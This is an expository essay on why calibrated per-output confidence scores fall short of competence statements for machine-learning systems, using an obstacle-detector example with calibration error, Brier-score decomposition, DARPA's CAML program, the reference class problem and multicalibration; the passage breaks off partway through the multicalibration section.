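# Why calibrated confidence scores fall short as statements of machine competence

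## Confidence scores, competence statements and what operators decide with them

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that a machine-learning system attaches to one output as the probability that it is correct, much like a forecaster's "70 percent chance of rain." A competence statement describes how well a system performs a task under named conditions, including where it fails and where nobody has tested it. A condition is any describable feature of the situation that changes how well the system performs, such as darkness or the type of question. Scores and competence statements are both meant for an operator, the person who decides whether to use the system, for what, and under how much supervision. Researchers have good methods for producing and correcting scores, so one might ask whether a good enough score would make the competence statement unnecessary.

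Take an obstacle detector on a delivery vehicle. A camera feeds it images, and for each image the detector outputs "obstacle" or "clear". On one image it outputs "obstacle" with a score of 0.9. The same detector could also come with a short written statement:

> In daylight, the detector finds obstacles early enough for the vehicle to stop. At dusk it misses too many to meet that standard. Nobody has tested it in snow.

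The confidence score of 0.9 applies to a single image, while the competence statement describes the detector and covers images the camera has not taken yet. The statement cannot help determine whether the grey shape in this image is a rock.

### Calibration and how researchers measure it

A score is useful only if it bears some relation to how often the outputs are right. Calibration is the name for the relation that most researchers aim at. Let X be the input, f(X) the score, and let Y equal 1 when the output is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Then, following the definition in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), the scores are calibrated if, for every score p that the system gives,

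$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p.$$

A system is fully calibrated if, for every score p, a fraction p of the outputs with that score are correct. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with ten inputs that all have a score of 0.7. The system is calibrated at that score if it gets seven of them right, but not if it gets four right.

The probability in the formula is taken over a set of cases, which for the detector is a particular mix of images. The same detector can lose its calibration on a different mix. Calibration is also distinct from accuracy. A detector that is right on 90 percent of images and scores every image 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose which images to check again.

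To check calibration on a finite sample, researchers usually divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, or bins, and put each output into the bin that contains its score, as *Socrates Loss* (2026) describes. A reliability diagram plots the fraction of correct outputs in each bin against the bin's average score, so perfect calibration gives the diagonal line. Points above the diagonal indicate underconfidence and points below it overconfidence, as *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) explains. *LiST* (2026) traces the diagram to Murphy and Winkler in 1977.

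Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number. With n outputs in total, and acc and conf standing for the fraction correct and the average score in bin B,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{\ell} \frac{|B_\ell|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_\ell) - \mathrm{conf}(B_\ell)\bigr|.$$

Suppose the detector processes 100 images. Sixty fall into a bin with an average score of 0.9, and 48 of those outputs are right, so the accuracy is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. The other forty fall into a bin with an average score of 0.6, and 26 are right, so the accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. *LiST* describes a signed variant that drops the absolute value, so that overconfidence in one bin offsets underconfidence in another. Here the signed value is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.04, which indicates net overconfidence.

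An older measure, the Brier score of 1950, is the mean squared difference between each confidence score and the outcome. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* treats a Brier score of zero as perfect calibration, which is slightly imprecise. The detector that always reports 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.09, because the Brier score also depends on how well the confidence scores separate right outputs from wrong ones.

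When scores and accuracy disagree, engineers can recalibrate by adjusting the scores after training to match observed accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) reported that miscalibration in modern networks got worse even as their classification error fell, and that the simplest remedy, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. A network produces raw numbers, called logits, and a fixed function turns them into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant, T, before that step. Engineers choose T using cases kept out of training. With T = 2, a two-way detector's 0.9 becomes 0.75 and its 0.6 becomes 0.55.

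Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive constant. The largest logit stays the largest, so the detector's predicted class doesn't change, as *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) points out. Two images with the same score before scaling also have the same score after it, even if one shows a road at noon and the other a road at dusk.

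The engineers chose T using the cases they had. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build or test a system and those it handles in use. For the detector, the first snowfall would be an example. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that, for a long time, most of the field evaluated new calibration methods on data that resembled the data used for calibration.

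Results are worse under distribution shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted the temperature on clear satellite images and measured calibration on cloudy ones. For models pretrained on Earth-observation data, the ECE at one level of cloud was 0.400 before recalibration and 0.403 after it, so confidence and accuracy still differed by about 40 percentage points on average. A more elaborate method roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clear images, from about 0.036 to about 0.108. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recalibration still helped significantly when images were mildly distorted, but could make calibration worse under severe shift.

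### What DARPA asked for in 2019

On January 31, 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a program called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) to address gaps in what operators could find out about learning systems. These systems could perform well in settings similar to those they had learned in. But according to the program page, DARPA's *CAML*, they could not communicate their task strategies, how complete their training was for a given task, which factors might influence their actions, or how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions. A confidence score on each image provides none of the first three kinds of information. It helps with the fourth only if somebody sorts the scores by condition and checks them against outcomes.

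The formal solicitation followed on February 19. Until then, operators had relied on conventional testing to predict how a machine would perform. The solicitation, transcribed in StratML's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, calls this "increasingly unrealistic for end users" because the systems and their surroundings had become so complex. It divides the work into four technical areas.

The first area is a memory of experience, in which the system should record the conditions it meets in operation. Users specify some of these conditions in advance, and the system has to discover others by learning what its behavior depends on. For the detector, users might list "dusk", while "low sun on a wet road" might turn up only in the record of its misses.

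The second area describes the system's task strategies, which are general patterns in what it does and the circumstances that control them. DARPA's example for a self-driving car is "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly." Such a rule lets an operator anticipate the car's behavior, though it doesn't measure success. Someone who needs a parcel delivered quickly over dirt roads can tell before the car leaves that it may be too slow.

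The third area combines the first two. The system should use its record of experience and its strategies to work out its competence for a given task, then produce what DARPA calls competency statements in a form that people can understand. The fourth area was demonstration on military platforms. The program was scheduled for three years of research and one of demonstration (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019). Four contractors shared $20.9 million: SRI International, Raytheon BBN Technologies, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging, and BAE Systems. The program is now complete.

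According to the official synopsis, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, DARPA would evaluate the accuracy of the machine's report about its competence, not how people perceive that competence. This separates the engineering question from the study of human perception, but a project could do well by the program's own standard without any evidence that operators made better decisions.

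In DARPA's launch announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), program manager Jiangying Zhou gives the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars for a trip at night in the rain. In those conditions, the first car distinguishes people from inanimate objects with 90 percent accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The second is 99 percent accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times.

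Zhou left the choice to the rider, but the second car looks better on the numbers. Suppose it made one error in 99 attempts. A standard 95 percent confidence interval would then run from about 94 percent to nearly 100. Even the low end is above the first car's 90 percent, so the small sample is not by itself a reason to prefer the first car. A better reason would be that the second car's few runs covered only light rain, or only well-lit streets, which a count of runs would not show.

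### The parts of a competence statement

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful definition of a competence statement. The agent is the algorithms, models and data that make the decisions. It works in a context, which includes the environment, the hardware and any constraints on the task. An evaluator compares the agent's outcomes with a standard that somebody has set, and the competence statement is the result of that comparison.

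In the running example, a truck delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. A loose statement of competence would be that the truck can carry heavy loads through city streets in hot, humid weather. An operator could plan around a narrower statement, such as that the truck can avoid the gang on this road network over a range of 80 km, with 200 kg of doughnuts, at no more than 50 km/h, while the roadside sensors are between 0 and 30 °C. The narrower statement does not cover conditions outside those limits.

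The same example shows why the task needs as much care as the surroundings. A truck that can deliver doughnuts can presumably deliver bread or medical supplies, since the cargo does not change the difficulty. But it may not be able to follow an instruction to save fuel or avoid potholes if the designers did not allow for it. These are task variants, versions of a task that differ in goal, difficulty or required standard, and a machine that succeeds on one may not succeed on another.

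Zhou's example of the two cars includes the amount of experience behind the figure, which a comparison with a standard can leave out. In the statement about the obstacle detector, daylight and dusk are contexts, finding obstacles is the outcome, and stopping in time is the standard. The detector has no experience with snow, and the line stating this is easy to skip, but it may be the most valuable of the three for an operator in a northern city in November.

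### Three decisions, and when operators make them

The solicitation lists three decisions that competence statements should inform. The operator chooses which machine to send based on what the task requires, and decides how much autonomy to grant it based on the strategy it proposes. The operator, or the machine itself, also adapts its behavior to the operating conditions.

An operator with two self-driving vehicles and a delivery due at dusk might send the one with the better record at dusk, put a safety driver in it, and lower its top speed as the light fades. People also have to choose between software systems. Route Fifty's *How's my driving?* (2019), a report on the solicitation, mentions a scenario in which a person asks several image-recognition systems which of them is best at identifying a given kind of subject, such as cars or trucks.

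A per-image score is not available in time for the first two decisions, because f(X) cannot be computed until there is an image X. When the dispatcher picks a vehicle and decides whether it needs a driver, the camera has taken no images of tonight's road, so there are no scores to consult, however well calibrated they will be once the vehicle sets off. The supervisor in the doughnut example is in the same position, since they can approve or abort a delivery run before it starts but have no detailed control afterwards.

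The dispatcher could, to a degree, use scores from past runs instead. If the scores were calibrated over those runs, their average equals the fraction of outputs that were right, which gives a rough forecast for future runs under the same mix of conditions. To forecast a run at dusk, the dispatcher needs results from past runs at dusk, so somebody must have recorded the light on each run and checked accuracy separately for each lighting condition. Such a record already contains most of what a competence statement would include.

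The argument applies to scores on single outputs, not to probabilities in general. A machine can also give a probability of success for a whole task in advance. In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) built a robot that answers questions about its tasks before, during and after a mission. They consider the stage before the mission the time to decide the robot's role in a team. One of the robot's stored actions is a short dance with a success probability of 0.9. Unlike the detector's 0.9, this number comes with conditions: the robot must start with its arms down and head straight, and it must remain standing throughout.

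There is some evidence that reports of this kind affect the second decision. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), people worked with a robot that reported, before each task, its confidence in meeting their expectations. They kept more control when the reported confidence was low and handed over more when it was high, and task failures decreased. But the tasks were short and simple, and the paper warns that a report made before a longer task can become outdated during it.

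Advance statements can go out of date, which matters most for the third decision because it continues throughout the run. For example, debris can block a road that was open an hour ago. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a way to update the robot's confidence during the task. Before setting out, the robot simulates the task many times and estimates its confidence of reaching the user's goal, such as finishing within 60 seconds. On the way, it compares each observation with what the simulations predicted. When an observation is too improbable, the robot runs the simulations again from its current position and sends the supervisor a new confidence level. The timing argument is much weaker here, since inputs are now arriving and information computed from them can help.

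A calibrated score is the right tool for deciding whether to accept a particular output or have somebody check it, a later decision that the solicitation does not list. Suppose the detector outputs "obstacle", and the vehicle can either take a detour or stop and ask a remote supervisor to look at the image. Asking takes one minute, and a needless detour takes twenty. At a score of 0.9, taking the detour wastes 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes on average, so the vehicle should ask. At 0.97, the expected waste is 0.6 minutes, so it should take the detour. The break-even point is a score of 0.95.

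That calculation needs a number that behaves like a probability, and calibration provides one. An overconfident score would lead to too few checks. A competence statement would be a poor substitute because "good in daylight" applies equally to a sharp image and to one with glare across the lens, whereas the score can differ between the two. The calculation is right on average over all the images that share a score. If some of those images were taken in daylight and others at dusk, and the chance of a correct answer differs between the two groups, the same rule can lead to unnecessary checks on the daylight images or too few checks on the dusk images.

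## What a perfectly calibrated score leaves open

Suppose the detector processes 1,000 images and gives each a score of 0.9. It is right on 784 of the 800 daylight images (98 percent) but only 116 of the 200 dusk images (58 percent). Altogether, 900 of the 1,000 outputs are right, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. The ECE is zero, and the reliability diagram has a single point, which lies on the diagonal.

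The next run takes place entirely at dusk. The detector goes on giving 0.9, and 58 percent of its outputs are right. If a fraction p of the images on a run come from dusk, the accuracy is

$$0.98(1-p) + 0.58p = 0.98 - 0.40p.$$

This equals 0.9 only when p is 0.2, the dusk share among the original images. If half the images are from dusk, accuracy falls to 0.78. The detector is unchanged and the original images included both conditions, so the drop comes only from a change in their proportions, which is a mild distribution shift.

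Relying on the single score also wastes time on the original mix, where calibration is perfect. In the earlier detour decision, asking a remote supervisor took one minute, a needless detour took twenty, and the break-even score was 0.95. If all 1,000 outputs are "obstacle", the vehicle asks about every one because the score is below break-even, and this takes 1,000 minutes. But in daylight, taking the detour without asking would waste only 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 minutes on average, while at dusk it would waste 8.4. A rule that asked only at dusk would lose 800 × 0.4 + 200 × 1 = 520 minutes. The vehicle loses the other 480 because daylight and dusk images have the same score.

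No other way of using the score would save those minutes. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues proved in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) that recalibrating a score and then applying the threshold that minimizes expected loss gives the best decision rule among all rules that use only the score. Here the only alternative to always asking is to take the detour for some or all of the images, chosen at random, and always taking it would use 2,000 minutes. A similar guarantee holds for long sequences of decisions. Foster and Hart showed in *Proper Calibeating* (2026) that, for all bounded payoffs at once, someone who acts on calibrated forecasts does as well in the long run as if they had known in advance how often the event would follow each forecast.

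That is a strong argument for calibration because it holds for every operator, whatever their costs. But it only compares ways of using the same score, and the 480 minutes depend on the light level, which the score leaves out.

### Three sources of error

A standard result makes this precise. Let S be the score f(X), with X and Y as before. Let C be the fraction of correct outputs among all those with the same score, so that calibration means S = C. Finally, let Q be the true probability of success, the chance of a correct output given everything in the input:

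$$C = P(Y=1 \mid S), \qquad Q = P(Y=1 \mid X).$$

The light level is visible in the image, so Q can differ between daylight and dusk even where S does not. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, proved that the expected loss splits into three parts for a whole family of loss measures, including the Brier score. For the Brier score, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, write the result as

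$$E[(S-Y)^2] = E[(S-C)^2] + E[(C-Q)^2] + E[Q(1-Q)].$$

The first part is the calibration loss, the squared gap between the score and the observed accuracy at that score. The second is the grouping loss, which comes from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities of success. The third is the irreducible loss, which remains even if every score equals Q, because an output with a 58 percent chance of being right can still be either right or wrong.

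For the 1,000 images, S and C are both 0.9, so the calibration loss is zero. The other two are

$$\text{grouping: } 0.8\,(0.9-0.98)^2 + 0.2\,(0.9-0.58)^2 = 0.0256,$$

$$\text{irreducible: } 0.8 \times 0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.58 \times 0.42 = 0.0644.$$

The sum is 0 + 0.0256 + 0.0644 = 0.09. A direct count gives the same result. The 900 correct outputs contribute 0.01 each and the 100 wrong ones contribute 0.81 each, for a total of 90, or 0.09 per image.

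These figures use the single-outcome form of the Brier score. Kull and Flach add the squared errors for both outcomes, "correct" and "wrong", which would double every number. The figures also assume a constant success rate within each condition. If the detector were right on 80 percent of half the dusk images and on 36 percent of the other half, the dusk average would still be 58 percent and the total would still be 0.09. But the grouping loss would rise to about 0.035, and the irreducible loss would fall by as much as the grouping loss rose.

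What counts as "irreducible" depends on the input. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split this third part further by imagining an observer who has more information than the features in X. An infrared sensor might reveal which dusk images the detector will get wrong, and some of the 0.0644 would then be avoidable.

The next table shows what happens when the score stays at 0.9 and only the share of dusk images changes.

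| Dusk share | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.0064 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0260 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0644 | 0.0900 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.0144 | 0.0400 | 0.1316 | 0.1860 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.1024 | 0 | 0.2436 | 0.3460 |

The all-dusk run has no grouping loss, because all the images have the same true probability of success. It has a calibration loss of 0.1024 instead, the square of the 32-point gap between 0.9 and 0.58. The dusk images had the same gap in the original set, but the daylight images offset it, so an engineer who measured only calibration on that set would not have detected the problem.

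Two detectors with the same grouping loss can harm an operator's decisions by different amounts. Another detector might also give 0.9 to everything, but have a true probability of success of 0.95 on about 911 of 1,000 images and about 0.39 on the rest. Its average accuracy is 0.9 and its grouping loss is also 0.0256. But no image is above the break-even point of 0.95, so always asking is the right policy and the vehicle loses no time. Perez-Lebel and colleagues could therefore give only upper and lower bounds on the loss to decisions. The exact loss depends on how many true probabilities lie on the other side of the threshold from the score, and how far past it they are.

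### Why recalibration leaves the grouping loss alone

Like temperature scaling, any recalibration that uses only the score keeps images with equal scores together. For the detector, the only freedom is to replace 0.9 with another number x for all 1,000 images, and the expected squared error is then

$$0.9(1-x)^2 + 0.1x^2 = 0.09 + (x-0.9)^2.$$

The best choice is x = 0.9, the score the detector already gives. Lowering x would make the score less overconfident on dusk images but more underconfident on daylight images by the same amount, and there are four times as many daylight images.

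Kull and Flach give an example with eight cases and two models. Both models give a probability of 0.9 to the first four cases. For the other four, one gives 0.3 and the other 0.4. Their Brier scores (in the doubled form) are 0.50 and 0.47, and they differ only because of calibration loss. The grouping loss is 0.0625 for both models because they group the cases the same way. Perfect recalibration would make the models' outputs identical, with 0.75 for the first four cases and 0.5 for the rest.

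Recalibration can still come with strong guarantees. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) analyze a procedure that replaces each forecast with the average outcome on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave that same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration loss, for any sequence of outcomes. The sum of grouping and irreducible loss, which they call refinement, is the lowest Brier score that any relabeling of the same forecasts can reach. Their later paper shows that the same relabeling is best for every proper scoring rule, the family of loss measures that includes the Brier score.

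To reduce the grouping loss, an engineer has to base the new score on information beyond the old score, such as the light level. The grouping loss is zero only when the score determines the true probability of success.

Even the highest possible accuracy does not guarantee that calibrated scores are close to the true probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a classifier that is calibrated and makes the best possible predictions, although every one of its scores differs from the true probability. A two-way classifier is as accurate as it can be if each of its answers has at least an even chance of being right. Among cases with the same score, the true probabilities can therefore vary as long as they stay on the correct side of one half and average to that score.

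The obstacle detector is an example of this. Its outputs are more likely to be right than wrong both in daylight (0.98) and at dusk (0.58), so reversing any of them would lower its accuracy. It is perfectly calibrated, yet none of its 1,000 scores equals the true probability of success. A more extreme detector could be certain to be right on 800 images and have a 0.5 probability of being right on each of the other 200, with the same 90 percent accuracy, the same scores and perfect calibration.

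Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux also collected passages from published work that treat calibrated scores as true probabilities. The confusion is understandable, because nobody can observe Q for a single image, which produces only one outcome, right or wrong. Engineers can, however, divide the images that share a score into regions and compare the accuracy in each. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the variance in accuracy between regions is a lower bound on the grouping loss, and they use an estimator based on this idea to find grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks.

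How much the bound recovers depends on the choice of regions. If an engineer divides the 1,000 images into daylight and dusk, the bound recovers the full 0.0256, but dividing them into odd and even file numbers recovers roughly nothing and leaves the dusk failures hidden. A person or a search procedure therefore has to propose light as a way to divide the images.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

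An engineer who has never looked at the images, but knows that the detector is right 90 percent of the time, can attach 0.9 to every output and pass a calibration test on the same mix of images. Forecasters have long known about this problem in weather prediction. Foster and Hart describe a place where it rains only on odd days. One forecaster gives a 100 percent chance of rain on odd days and 0 percent on even days, while another gives 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25, which comes entirely from refinement.

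The constant forecaster needs to know the overall frequency of rain and needs it to stay the same. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that calibration requires neither. They treated forecasting as a game in which an opponent picks the weather. The opponent can always win if the forecaster uses a fixed rule without randomness. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) draws on the statistician David Oakes' argument for this. The opponent can work out each forecast in advance and send rain only when it is below 50 percent, which leaves the forecasts miscalibrated.

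Foster and Vohra's forecaster chooses each forecast partly at random, so the opponent has to set the day's weather without knowing the draw. With the right randomization, the forecasts become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes. The forecaster needs no theory of the weather and no data except whether it rained on earlier days.

The short proof in *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) starts with a forecaster who knows the opponent's strategy, including any randomization. Each day, this forecaster can calculate the probability of rain and round it to the nearest value on a fixed grid, such as 5, 15, 25 percent and so on up to 95. Over many days, the law of large numbers brings the observed frequencies close to the forecasts, so the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for finite games between two opposed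 players, then implies that a single randomized strategy does equally well against all opponents, known or unknown.

With N possible forecasts, N³ days are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N. That is 1,000 days for ten forecasts and an error of ten percentage points, or a million days for a hundred forecasts and an error of one point. Researchers are still studying how much the original rate can be improved, including in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026). According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true". The paper appeared seven years after the technical report.

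The theorem implies that a program could produce calibrated scores for the detector without ever opening an image, provided somebody tells it after each output whether the detector was right. Passing a calibration test is therefore no evidence that the scores contain any information about the images. Most real detectors' scores surely do contain some, and the test is still useful because failing it shows that something is wrong. The statistician Philip Dawid calls the weakest form of calibration a "sanity check" in this sense.

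The theorem also depends on feedback. If dusk fell during the run and error reports kept arriving, the scores would have to move from 0.9 toward 0.58 to stay calibrated, an adjustment that a temperature parameter fixed in the factory can't make. But the scores would adjust only after the misses, and on an ordinary delivery run there may be nobody reporting them.

### Which cases the 0.9 is about

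A score of 0.9 on a dusk image is correct for the 1,000 images as a whole but badly wrong for the 200 dusk images. The image belongs to both sets, and also to the images of wet roads, the images from this camera, and the images with a grey shape near the edge. The detector may have a different accuracy on each. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) considers how likely a man called Sam is to die in the next 12 months. An insurer can look up people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking and exercise, and use their death rate. But the answer depends on which characteristics the insurer picks, and it ignores whatever else the insurer knows about Sam. Adding more characteristics doesn't settle the matter, because the matching group shrinks until it contains only Sam, who has no death rate.

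In another of Dawid's examples, a student named Karl is about to take a statistics exam. One estimate of his risk of failing is his own failure rate over all his other exams, and another is the failure rate of all the other students in statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ. An operator sending the detector out at dusk has the same choice between this detector's record in all conditions and the record of similar detectors at dusk.

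Doctors use several statistical models of disease risk that are each valid for the population as a whole but can give the same patient very different risks, as Stern (2010) points out in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*. No one can settle the disagreement by measuring the patient's own probability, because the patient has only one outcome to observe. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes that it is unclear what an individual probability means.

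In Dawid's view, there are no objective individual risks, only risks relative to a stated body of information. He asks for forecasts that use this information and stay calibrated on every subset of cases it can pick out, such as the Tuesdays after two days of rain. Any two sets of forecasts that meet this standard must agree in the long run. Multicalibration is a related but more practical idea that requires calibration only on a chosen collection of groups. Q in the decomposition is also relative to a body of information, in this case what is in the image.

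Forecasts based on more information vary, but they average out to the forecast based on less. If a fifth of the images come from dusk, the detector's 0.58 for dusk images and 0.98 for the rest average to 0.9. Neither level of detail is uniquely right, but Dawid argues that someone who has the more detailed information should use it, and a dispatcher planning a run at dusk knows it will be dusk.

Competence statements also face the reference class problem. "At dusk, the detector is right 58 percent of the time" is an average too, and it might combine 70 percent on dry roads with 30 percent on wet ones. Dividing the cases further also makes each figure less certain. With 116 correct outputs out of 200, a 95 percent confidence interval for the accuracy at dusk runs from about 51 to 65 percent. If only 12 of those images show wet roads and the detector got 7 right, the interval runs from about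 28 to 85 percent, which is too wide to be much use. Dawid describes the same trade-off for risk assessors, who may do better to rely on a few simple characteristics whose frequencies they can check.

A competence statement includes its reference class, so an operator who reads "at dusk" can compare it with tonight's plan and notice if the statement doesn't apply. But a score of 0.9 comes with no description of the cases behind it. The operator could find one in the test report, if the engineers recorded the mix of cases.

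### Do better scoring rules solve the problem?

Defenders of confidence scores can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that calibration was never supposed to be the only requirement. Statisticians usually judge forecasts with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which is a loss measure that a forecaster minimizes in expectation by giving the true probability. A proper scoring rule penalizes both miscalibration and lumping different cases together.

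With 0.9 on every image, the detector has a Brier score of 0.09. If it gave 0.98 in daylight and 0.58 at dusk, it would be right on exactly the same images, but its Brier score would improve to 0.0644. The constant forecaster likewise has a worse Brier score than the perfect weather forecaster, and Foster and Hart conclude that one should test experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

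This is right as advice on choosing between two scores for the same task, but it is less helpful to an operator who has one detector and its total loss. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux note that a Brier score of 0.15 could mean the probabilities are as good as they can be on a hard task, or poor on an easy one. The total doesn't separate the grouping loss from the irreducible loss, and only the grouping loss is a reason to improve the score.

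A total also weights each failure by how often it came up in the test. When the constant score is calibrated, the grouping loss in the example is

$$0.16\,p(1-p),$$

where p is again the dusk share. At p = 0.2 this is 0.0256. If only 1 percent of the test images come from dusk, the calibrated constant is 0.976, the total Brier score is an excellent 0.023, and the grouping loss is less than 0.002. The detector is just as bad at dusk as before. On an all-dusk run its Brier score would be 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 one gets by giving 0.5 to everything.

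Even when detectors have no grouping loss, an operator can't tell from their summary figures which one to use in particular conditions. Suppose two detectors both give a score of 0.98 to 800 images and 0.58 to 200, and every score equals the true probability of success. The first detector gives its low scores at dusk. The second works equally well in all light but gives its low scores on wet roads. Their Brier scores, reliability diagrams and accuracies are identical, yet on a dry road at dusk the first will be right 58 percent of the time and the second 98 percent.

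Good scores have a real advantage here, because the dispatcher could get the answer from the individual scores without checking any outputs against the truth. She could run both detectors on a few hundred dusk images from dry roads and average each one's scores, which would give about 0.58 and 0.98. The original detector gives 0.9 to everything, so its average would also be 0.9, which would falsely reassure her.

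The shortcut therefore works only if the scores are right at dusk, which calibration on the original mix doesn't establish. Somebody has to check a sample of dusk outputs against the correct answers at least once. For snow, there may be no images to run the model on.

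## Adding conditions to the score, and what it costs

The dispatcher's shortcut, averaging scores over unlabeled dusk images, would always work if every score equaled Q, the true probability of success. For any set A of inputs,

$$P(Y=1 \mid X \in A) = E[\,Q \mid X \in A\,].$$

Averaging Q over dusk images gives the accuracy at dusk, and the same method works for wet roads. The dispatcher could even get the accuracy under a condition nobody thought of during testing by averaging Q over a folder of unlabeled images that meet it. A competence statement would then be little more than a table of averages. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point in terms of calibration, namely that the true probabilities are calibrated within every collection of groups at once.

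This is the strongest argument for scores, and its mathematics is correct. The dispatcher would still need images from each condition, and someone would have to work out from the per-image accuracy whether the vehicle stops in time. But the main difficulty is getting a score that equals Q or comes close enough.

### Competence at a single input

One approach is to estimate more carefully, for each input, how likely the system is to do well enough. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, let the user choose an error measure and a tolerance δ, and define competence at an input x as

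$$P(\text{error} < \delta \mid x).$$

If the error is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, any δ between 0 and 1 gives ordinary confidence. Other error measures set other standards. Cross-entropy error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class, so with δ = 0.2 the model is competent only if that probability was above about 0.82. The same image can therefore have different competence values when the task requires a different standard.

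Nobody knows the true class when the system is in use, so Rajendran and LeVine estimate competence with what they call the ALICE score:

$$P(D \mid x)\,\sum_j \mathbf{1}[\text{error}(c_j) < \delta]\;P(c_j \mid x, D).$$

For each class the model was trained on, the method checks whether the output would be within tolerance if that class were the true one. It then adds up the probabilities of the classes that pass, which come from a separate classifier trained on the network's internal features. The score is this sum multiplied by P(D | x), the probability that the input comes from the training distribution. To estimate P(D | x), the method compares the distance between the input's features and those of the training examples with the distances among the training examples themselves.

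Suppose the detector gives "obstacle" a probability of 0.9 on a dusk image, and the error tolerance δ is 0.2. The cross-entropy error is about 0.11 if there is an obstacle, which is within tolerance, but 2.3 if the road is clear. If the separate classifier gives "obstacle" a probability of 0.8 and the familiarity is 0.5, the ALICE score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The full derivation has another term for competence on unfamiliar inputs. Rajendran and LeVine had no way to estimate it and set it to zero, so the score may underestimate competence.

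One test used a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, with pictures of house numbers mixed into the test images. When 90 percent of the images were house numbers, ALICE reached an average precision of 0.87 at ranking the images the network was competent on, against 0.46 for the network's own confidence. Without the familiarity factor, ALICE's precision fell to 0.10, the same as the share of photographs in the mix. The error measure in this test depended only on whether the image belonged to a known class, so every known class passed the tolerance check and familiarity was the only factor left. The result is good evidence for the novelty detector inside ALICE, but not for the rest of the formula. ALICE's larger gains came with badly trained networks. On a well-trained network and a standard set of 100 image classes, it scored 0.978, against 0.975 for the network's own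 confidence.

Rajendran and LeVine also found the scores fairly well calibrated, but they checked this by sorting the scores into ten bins, which doesn't rule out a grouping loss.

### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated, up to a tolerance α, within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed it out of a concern about fairness. A lender could assign everyone in a poor community the same score, the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The scores would be calibrated for that community, but they would hurt the members who are likely to repay.

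The algorithm finds a group and a score level where the score and the accuracy differ, replaces the score there with the observed accuracy, and repeats until no large gap remains. Take the 1,000 images from before, all scored 0.9, and three groups: daylight, dusk and wet roads. Suppose the detector is right on 18 of the 60 dusk images that show wet roads, and on 98 of the 100 daylight images that do. If the algorithm always makes the most valuable correction first, it proceeds as follows.

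| Step | Images corrected | Number | Old score | New score | Brier score afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Dusk | 200 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.0695 |
| 2 | Daylight | 800 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.0644 |
| 3 | Wet roads with score 0.58 | 60 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.0597 |
| 4 | Dusk with score 0.58 | 140 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.0577 |

Steps 1 and 2 remove the grouping loss between daylight and dusk. Step 3 finds the wet roads at dusk, although nobody listed that combination, because the score already separates dusk from daylight by then. This was partly luck, since the guarantee doesn't cover overlaps between the listed groups. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of images corrected times the square of the gap. The Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the process has to stop.

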